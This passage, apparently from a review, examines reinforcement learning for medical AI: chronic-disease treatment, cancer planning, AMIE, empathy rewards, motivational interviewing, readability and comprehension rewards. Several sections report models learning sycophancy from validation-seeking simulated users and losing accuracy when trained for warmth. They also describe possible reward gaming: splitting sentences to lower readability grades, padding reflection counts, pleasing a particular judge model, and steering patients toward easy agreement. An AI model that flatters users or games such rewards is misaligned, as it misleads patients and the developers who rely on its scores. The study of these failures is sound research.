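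Singh and colleagues, who work at Altitude, argue that long-term illness suits reinforcement learning better than intensive care does. Patients generate dozens to hundreds of decisions a year, and doctors regularly measure blood pressure, HbA1c and cholesterol. ACCESS, a US Medicare payment scheme, sets targets that a developer can use as rewards. Gottesman and colleagues made a similar point when they contrasted sepsis with diabetes, where a reward could come at every step. Regular measurement solves the problem of delayed rewards, but it doesn't show what another plan would have done, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that heart failure and chronic kidney disease have no clean numerical target. Their results come from synthetic patients. In their diabetes simulation, the standard way of learning from records did worse than the simulated clinicians, and the method beat them only after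 giving more weight to decisions by more capable clinicians.

Reinforcement learning looks most promising where feedback is fast. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system to set insulin doses for hospital patients, using a patient model learned from 12,981 people's records. In a trial with 16 patients, average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, and ordinary hospital care might have lowered blood sugar too. Hospital staff can also make sure patients get their insulin and regular meals, but a man working night shifts has nobody to do that for him.

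Even here, one of the main measures of success was how closely the system's doses matched the doctors'. Wang and colleagues also report that patients did best when their actual dose was close to the dose the system recommended. But Gottesman and colleagues had tested that kind of evidence in sepsis and found that it could also make random treatment, or no treatment, look good.

*Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the delay by optimising each round of advice without accounting for later rounds. This simplifies training, but it doesn't teach the model to recommend a change that is hard at first and helps months later.

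### Colon cancer: partial credit for a treatment plan

In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) tried to reward a treatment choice that has no single right answer. They place rewards on a scale from weakly to strongly verifiable, by how clearly and reliably the training system can tell whether the model met the clinical criteria. A reward for looking up the tumour's stage would be near the strong end, and a reward for choosing the best chemotherapy for the patient would be much nearer the weak end.

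The study used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, 665 of them for training and 142 for the final test. The model sees a one-line summary and has five turns to request facts from the record and recommend a first treatment. GPT-5.2 then compares the whole exchange with the oncologist's documented plan and reasoning. It gives 0 to 5 points each for information gathering ($I$), treatment ($T$) and reasoning ($E$):

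$$r = \frac{I + T + E}{15} - 0.2\,p - 0.4\,c$$

The penalties apply if the model makes a formatting error or an improper request ($p = 1$), or runs out of turns without recommending anything ($c = 1$). A treatment clinically equivalent to the recorded one can earn substantial credit, so the scoring is more lenient than requiring an exact match. The information score falls if the model asks too little or too much.

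Because GRPO treats rollouts with equal totals as equally good, Chen and colleagues also tried GDPO, a variant that standardises each score within the group before adding them up. It did better than GRPO with two of the three base models and slightly worse with the third, though they trained each version only once. The table shows the best result, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the 142 test patients:

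| Score | Llama, untrained | Llama with GDPO | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering (0–5) | 2.12 | 2.95 | 2.98 |
| Treatment (0–5) | 1.88 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| Reasoning (0–5) | 1.93 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| Recommended a treatment in time | 86% | 99% | 83% |
| Overall reward | 0.339 | 0.609 | 0.512 |

The small model's overall score was 0.097 higher than GPT-5.2's, but that score was also the reward the small model was trained on, while GPT-5.2 was not trained on the task. GPT-5.2 was also the judge in both training and testing, so the small model could have learned what this particular judge scores highly.

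About two-thirds of the small trained model's lead comes from the penalty for running out of turns, which happened in 17% of GPT-5.2's attempts. Those attempts presumably also scored close to zero for treatment. If they scored exactly zero, GPT-5.2 averaged about 3.25 for treatment when it finished, compared with about 3.49 for the trained model. Much of what the trained model learned was therefore to reach a decision within five turns. That is useful, but a clearer instruction might have got GPT-5.2 to do the same.

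Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules. They scored 0.573 overall, compared with 0.600 for the trained model and 0.544 for GPT-5.2. For treatment alone, the oncologists averaged 2.9 out of 5 and the trained model averaged 3.4. The most likely reason is that competent specialists often disagree with the recorded plan, while the model had learned what this hospital's oncologists tend to choose. Chen and colleagues deliberately used the recorded plan as the standard because good doctors sometimes have reasons to depart from guidelines. But this standard rewards the model for matching a departure whether or not it helped the patient.

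The study extends reinforcement learning from diagnosis to a first choice of treatment, and the untrained model's large improvement shows that partial credit can be a usable signal. But the study doesn't address care over months. Chen and colleagues write that "no clinical time elapses" in their system, and nothing the model recommends affects the patient. For the diabetic man, the equivalent would be choosing the prescription in January.

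### AMIE over several visits

Google's AMIE, the chatbot that took histories at the Boston clinic, has also managed simulated patients across visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases of three visits each. Actors played the patients in text chats. Specialists who didn't know which results came from AMIE rated its management reasoning as at least comparable to the physicians'. AMIE's treatments and investigations were more precise than the physicians', and its plans followed British clinical guidelines more closely.

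Guidelines were a natural standard because the researchers had designed the cases around them. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), notes that following guidelines so closely may or may not be an advantage with real patients, who often need flexibility. The actors worked from a scenario for each visit, so the study measured the quality of the plans and conversations, not whether anyone's health improved. Liévin and Palepu (2025), in *From diagnosis to treatment*, add that the short gaps between visits probably made the task easier than real care. The 100 cases did not include type 2 diabetes.

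AMIE's reinforcement learning used a learned reward model rather than verifiable rewards. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the developers first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on example dialogues, including simulated ones that ran over several visits. They then trained a reward model on preferences from clinicians and another Gemini model, and used it for reinforcement learning. This last stage used 13,104 examples from single-visit dialogues and 191 explanations of exam answers. Even for the exam questions, the reward was the reward model's score for the explanation, and no reward depended on how a patient fared at a later visit.

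The management plans come from a separate part of the system, which searches 627 guideline documents, writes four drafts and merges them into one plan in about 80 seconds. Liévin and Palepu attribute AMIE's management reasoning mainly to this extra computation and to the guidelines. A further experiment in the supplement supports them. The developers ran the full system with three different underlying models on the same 100 cases, with a simulated patient and a judge model. The table shows the percentage of visits that the judge rated favourably:

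| Quality | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same model after AMIE's training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about family history | 84.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Appropriate management plan | 79.0 | 72.3 | 93.7 |
| Monitored and adjusted the plan | 82.3 | 73.0 | 96.3 |

By this judge's ratings, AMIE's training improved history-taking but worsened management of the illness. The experiment doesn't separate fine-tuning from reinforcement learning, so either could have caused this. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general model without AMIE's training, did best on all three measures. It also played the patients and was used as the judge, which may have favoured its own style, but a general model also did well on a test with an answer key. On questions about American drug labels, with the labels provided, AMIE scored 72.0%, GPT-5 76.3% and the physicians 61.3%. AMIE's success in the *Nature* study is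 therefore evidence that good general models do well with access to guidelines, and almost no evidence about whether RLVR can improve long-term care.

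## Can empathy, behaviour change and patient understanding be rewarded?

The diabetic man's second tablet did little because he often forgot to take it on night shifts, and he never told his doctor. To advise him well, a model would need to make it easy for him to admit this, help him change his routine and explain the tablets in words he understood. Developers have tried to reward each of these abilities directly, and for each they had to find something a program could measure.

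### A simulated user's mood as the reward

In *RLVER* (short for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to comfort people by rewarding it when a simulated user felt better. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user, following a design from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). The user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation, a hidden intention and an emotion score between 0 and 100. After each reply from the model being trained, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the reply would make the user feel, changes the score and writes the user's next message. The conversation ends when the user reaches the goal, when the score drops to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

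"Verifiable" has a weaker meaning in RLVER than in RLVR. The simulator records its reasons, so a developer can see why the score fell after a particular reply, but there is no known result to compare the score with. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because it has no unique correct answer. RLVER's reward is a model's judgement, much like a rubric reward, except that the judging model also takes part in the conversation. Wang and colleagues note that the score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This correlation supports using the score to test models, but not necessarily to train them.

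The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with two training algorithms. Both trained versions wrote out their reasoning before each reply.

| Test | Before | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations (0–100) | 13.3 | 79.2 | 72.0 |
| Emotional conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% | 10% |
| Everyday chat (0–100) | 37.8 | 62.1 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 | 29.3 |
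| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 | 69.7 |

The gain in the first row is very large, and the model's other abilities changed by less than 3 points. But DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the model may have learned what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. When Wang and colleagues tested the PPO model on more reserved and demanding users, it scored 59.6, compared with 79.2 on the ordinary users. Training on the demanding users lowered both scores, to 66.4 on the ordinary users and 44.7 on the demanding ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

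Training also shifted the model from offering solutions to offering mostly praise and empathy, while advice stayed rare. That suits the task, because the prompt told the model that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood. But a patient with chest pain needs advice even if it makes them feel worse.

Later work refines the reward. *MICA* (2026) rewards the change in the simulated user's state at each turn rather than the state itself, because a cheerful user can still be happier after a tactless reply than a miserable user is after a kind one. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) balances emotional and cognitive goals as the user's needs change, so the model isn't trained on mood alone. *Evolving Support Priorities* also changes its criteria during the conversation, since a user may want reassurance first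 and practical guidance later.

### Users who want to hear that they are right

Almost a quarter of RLVER's simulated users (24.6%) have a hidden wish to be told that they weren't at fault. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from these users by training Qwen2.5-7B with the same kind of reward and varying the share of such users from 0 to 50%. They then gave it 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

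Before training, the model sided with 34% of the writers who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this figure, but training with them raised it by about 3 percentage points for each 10-point increase in their share.

The model might have lost its ability to recognise fault, or it might have become readier to take anyone's side. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of blameless writers the model sides with, $F$ the share of at-fault writers, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

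$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes blameless writers from those at fault, and a lower $c$ means that it sides with writers more readily. The untrained model had $H = 0.61$ and $F = 0.34$, which gives $d' = 0.69$ and $c = 0.07$. Raising the share of validation-seekers to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. These estimates imply that the model would still distinguish the two groups but would side with both more often, agreeing with about 79% of blameless writers and 49% of those at fault.

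Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. When users who were at fault asked to be told directly if they were wrong, the model's support for them still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points otherwise. This is probably because users' opening messages gave little clue to what they wanted, so the model learned one level of agreement for everyone. When training included each user's goal, the model sided with almost everyone who wanted validation, at fault or not, and became stricter with the rest. Neither habit would be safe in a doctor, who sometimes has to tell a patient seeking reassurance that skipping insulin put them in hospital.

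Reddit disputes are very different from medical conversations, and most of the experiments used one small model and one simulator. But the study changed only the mix of simulated users, so the cause of the flattery is unusually clear. Training for empathy doesn't have to produce flattery, since the model trained without validation-seekers didn't become more indulgent. Developers can therefore reduce flattery by checking which simulated users they train on. Penalties for undeserved agreement worked in only some training runs.

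### Does warmth make models less accurate?

In July 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported a broader problem in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The figures below come from the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers.

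The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the originals' on MedQA, and 7.4 points higher on average over four tests. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In a medical example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026), most models dismiss the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm one may begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

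Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They repeated the experiment with 15,870 conversations and added a comparison that kept ChatGPT's original answers. The table shows accuracy on MedQA in per cent:

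| Model | Before | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Training on warm answers did no more harm than training on ordinary ones, so the damage here seems to come from training on these conversations at all. This doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study kept their accuracy. The training set was almost ten times larger this time and the models were all small, so the training may have disrupted them more.

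Shi and colleagues also have evidence that warmth can do harm without any training. Prompting Llama to be very warm lowered its MedQA score from 55.0 to 42.6. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by only 2.4 points, and a prompt that limited warmth to emotional subjects raised Llama's score to 61.8. The risk from warmth therefore seems to depend on the model and on where the warmth is applied.

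All of that training was imitation. Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, in a single run on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score for answers to counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its MedQA score from 61 to 63, but factual recall fell from 35 to 29 and a measure of honesty from 26 to 20. One run with a small model isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a medical exam like MedQA could miss such declines.

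Patients' emotions can also affect a model's accuracy, whatever its own tone. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical reasoning questions, the untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering the question.

Newer models still have trouble with this balance. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic, but seven of the eight then withheld deserved support more often. A reward for empathy therefore needs to penalise both faults, which requires a judge that can identify when the user is right.

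### Motivational interviewing

Empathy is only part of helping someone change a habit. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people who are unsure about making a change, such as giving up smoking. The counsellor tries to draw out the person's own reasons for the change instead of arguing for it.

Trained raters score these sessions with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. They rate the whole session from 1 to 5 on four qualities, which *CAMI* (2025) defines:

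- **Cultivating change talk:** the counsellor encourages the client to speak in favour of the change and of being able to make it.
- **Softening sustain talk:** the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons to stay the same.
- **Partnership:** the counsellor treats the client as the main expert on how to change.
- **Empathy:** the counsellor tries to understand the client's point of view.

The raters also classify what the counsellor says in a random 20-minute segment, according to *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026). They compare the number of reflections, which restate what the client said, with the number of questions, and count complex reflections, which add meaning. Suppose the diabetic man says, "I know I should quit, but a cigarette is my only break on nights." A simple reflection would be "Smoking gives you a break." A complex one might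 be "You'd stop if you had another way to get through the shift."

A counsellor who asks 10 questions and makes 15 reflections, 9 of them complex, has a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.5 and 60% complex reflections. The usual thresholds for proficiency are 1.0 and 40%. A program could turn these counts into a reward, but a model could raise its ratio by repeating the patient's words after every message. The four overall ratings are harder to fake, but a person or a model has to assign them.

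Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, avoided rewarding MITI scores directly. They trained a small Llama model to write a counsellor's private thoughts, which a larger model then uses to compose the reply. Real counsellors don't record their thoughts, so GPT-4o reconstructed them from 110 demonstration sessions. The small model first imitated these thoughts. GRPO then rewarded it for covering the required points, for agreeing with the reconstructed thoughts, and for sound reasoning as scored by a general reward model. MITI served only as a test:

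| Measure | GPT-4o alone | With thoughts, after imitation | With thoughts, after GRPO | Skilled human counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| Complex reflections | 18.9% | 74.1% | 63.1% | 51.4% |
| Partnership (1–5) | 2.55 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 4.07 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 2.94 | 3.08 | 3.11 | 4.19 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added little. The finished system matched skilled counsellors fairly well on the counts but scored about a point lower on the ratings, which supports the suspicion that the counts are easier to match. It evoked motivation to change in 46.8% of simulated clients, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o also simulated the clients and gave the ratings, so its biases may have shaped much of the result.

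*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) warns that simulated clients often behave inconsistently, so success with them may not carry over to real people. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) measures how often such clients invent facts that aren't in their profile. A model can't learn to respond to a smoker's real obstacles if the simulator adds new ones during the conversation.

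### Did real people change?

Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, tested a chatbot on 106 smokers. They had developed it with clinicians who specialise in motivational interviewing. A week after one conversation, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a 10-point scale. In an automated assessment, 98% of the chatbot's utterances followed the method, a higher share than for human counsellors. But the smokers rated its empathy lower than human counsellors are typically rated.

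Following the method and seeming empathetic appear to be different things, so rewarding the first might not produce the second. Greater confidence is encouraging, but it isn't the same as quitting, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise came from the chatbot.

There is less evidence on quitting itself. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites a 2024 randomised trial in which a language-model chatbot for quitting smoking had promising results on quitting. It also cites a study in which only 14% of models' answers about quitting mentioned prescription medicines. A reward for conversational style wouldn't correct that omission, because a counsellor can score well on empathy and partnership without mentioning an effective drug.

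None of these studies shows that reinforcement learning on counselling scores or simulated clients changed what real people do. This is a little surprising, because smoking is one of the few counselling goals with an objective check, a carbon monoxide breath test that can show whether someone has smoked recently. But the test has the same drawbacks as HbA1c, whereas MITI scores are available immediately, which makes them a tempting substitute.

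### Shorter sentences

Patient education seems easier to reward because readability formulas already exist. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school year a reader needs to have reached:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A leaflet with 100 words, 150 syllables and 5 sentences gets a grade of 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 9.9. If an editor splits the same words into 10 sentences, the first term drops to 3.9 and the grade to 6.0, even though the leaflet explains its ideas no better.

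Splitting sentences can also change the meaning. "Stop the tablets if you are vomiting" has a grade of 4.0. "Stop the tablets. You may vomit." has a grade of 1.3, but the instruction to stop now applies to every patient. The formula also measures word difficulty poorly, because it counts syllables and so scores "stent" as easier than "vegetable".

Developers have still used the formula as a reward. In *RephQA* (2025), which covers public health questions, the GRPO reward rises as the grade approaches 6 and the share of professional terms falls. One version varies the credit each token receives according to where those terms occur. *RephQA* also warns that simplifying too far can remove qualifications and lose information. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024) reports this problem in training a model to simplify research writing, and concludes that such training needs an explicit guard against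 making sentences too short.

A reward for common words would also penalise rare words that matter medically, so *Health Text Simplification* (2024) dropped it from its comparison method. Its own method combines the Flesch-Kincaid grade with a reward learned from human feedback, which can give a low score to text that is simple but bad.

Some rewards are still based on surface features of the text. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) scores medical explanations for length, diversity and sentence structure, and relies on earlier training for the medical content. Its reward would therefore give full marks to a fluent, well-proportioned explanation of the wrong treatment.

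### Questions after reading

A more direct test is to ask readers questions afterwards. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) turns this into a reward. For each medical note, it uses 5 to 10 multiple-choice questions with three options each, and the reward during training is

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $T$ is the number of questions and $r_t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A patient going home with heart failure might face a question about what to do after gaining two kilograms in three days. An explanation that leaves this out can have an excellent Flesch-Kincaid grade, but the reader will probably get the question wrong.

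This brings back the answer key, which is now used to score the reader's understanding, while the model is free to explain in any way that works. Of these rewards, this one comes closest to RLVR in the strict sense.

Training needs thousands of answers, so the reader has to be a model, and a model already knows a lot of medicine. This weakens the reward, because if the model can answer four out of five questions without any explanation, a useless explanation still earns 0.8. Only the fifth question then separates good explanations from bad ones. The paper's guidelines reduce this problem by focusing the questions on the current hospital stay and the doctor's instructions, because a model can't work out details such as the date of the patient's next appointment from general knowledge.

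Someone who is tired, frightened or hard of hearing may still fail where the model succeeds. The chatbot could also learn to recite the likely answers, which a patient might choose correctly at first but forget within days. Nurses often ask patients to explain the plan in their own words, which is harder to do just by recognising the right answer. A judge model could grade these explanations, but it would also make errors.

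Questions can also check whether an explanation is true. *PlainQAFact* (2025) generates questions from a plain-language summary, answers them from the source document and compares those answers with the summary's. If the summary has "twice a day" where the source has "once a day", the answers won't match. This doesn't test whether anyone understands the summary, so it would work best alongside a comprehension test. A comprehension test alone could reward a model for clearly explaining something false.

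Even perfect understanding doesn't guarantee a good decision. Members of the public in the Oxford experiment didn't always accept a chatbot's correct suggestions, and some patients have good reasons to refuse what a doctor recommends.

### Choices that depend on the patient's values

Shared decision-making is the usual approach when a patient has more than one reasonable option. The doctor describes the options, including doing nothing, with the likely benefits and harms of each. The patient explains what matters to them, and the two choose together. Some patients would rather leave the choice to the doctor, and the doctor should respect that too.

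Invented numbers illustrate this for the two people with equally worn knees. Suppose an operation gives 8 points of pain relief and 6 points of disruption during recovery, while waiting gives 4 points of relief and no disruption. The hill walker, who has family to help, counts the disruption at 0.3 of its full weight, so the operation is worth 8 − 1.8 = 6.2, more than the 4 for waiting. The woman who cares for her disabled husband counts the disruption in full, so the operation is worth 8 − 6 = 2 and waiting is better. Few real patients could state their priorities so exactly.

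If the answer key is "operate" for both patients, asking how each would cope with the recovery can't raise the model's reward, because the reply doesn't change which answer is marked correct. With a small penalty for every question, like the 0.03 in Murphy and Saenz's simulated consultations, asking would lower the reward, so training would discourage the question the decision depends on. Even a key that accepts either option wouldn't reward the model for finding out which one suits the patient.

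A better reward would check whether the final choice fits each simulated patient's hidden priorities. Suppose the two knee patients send the same opening message, and a choice that fits earns 1. A model that always recommends surgery averages 0.5, while one that asks a single well-chosen question and acts on the reply averages 0.97. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that asking is essential, since a model that can't tell what each user wants may learn to give everyone the same response.

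Conversations with real patients are harder to score because many patients have no settled preference until they have talked through the options. The model's wording can influence that preference. "Nine in ten people recover well" and "one in ten has a problem" may describe the same operation but lead to different choices. If the reward depends on the patient agreeing at the end, the model can earn it by steering the patient towards whatever is easiest to agree on. The checker would also have to judge whether the model described the options fairly.

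Researchers have begun to measure how models handle patients' values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) examines how clinical language models respond when patients state their preferences, and the models' default leanings, such as how aggressive their treatment recommendations are. A model with a strong default could appear to respect patients' wishes whenever those wishes happened to match that default. A fair test would therefore change only the patient's stated priorities and check whether the advice changes with them.
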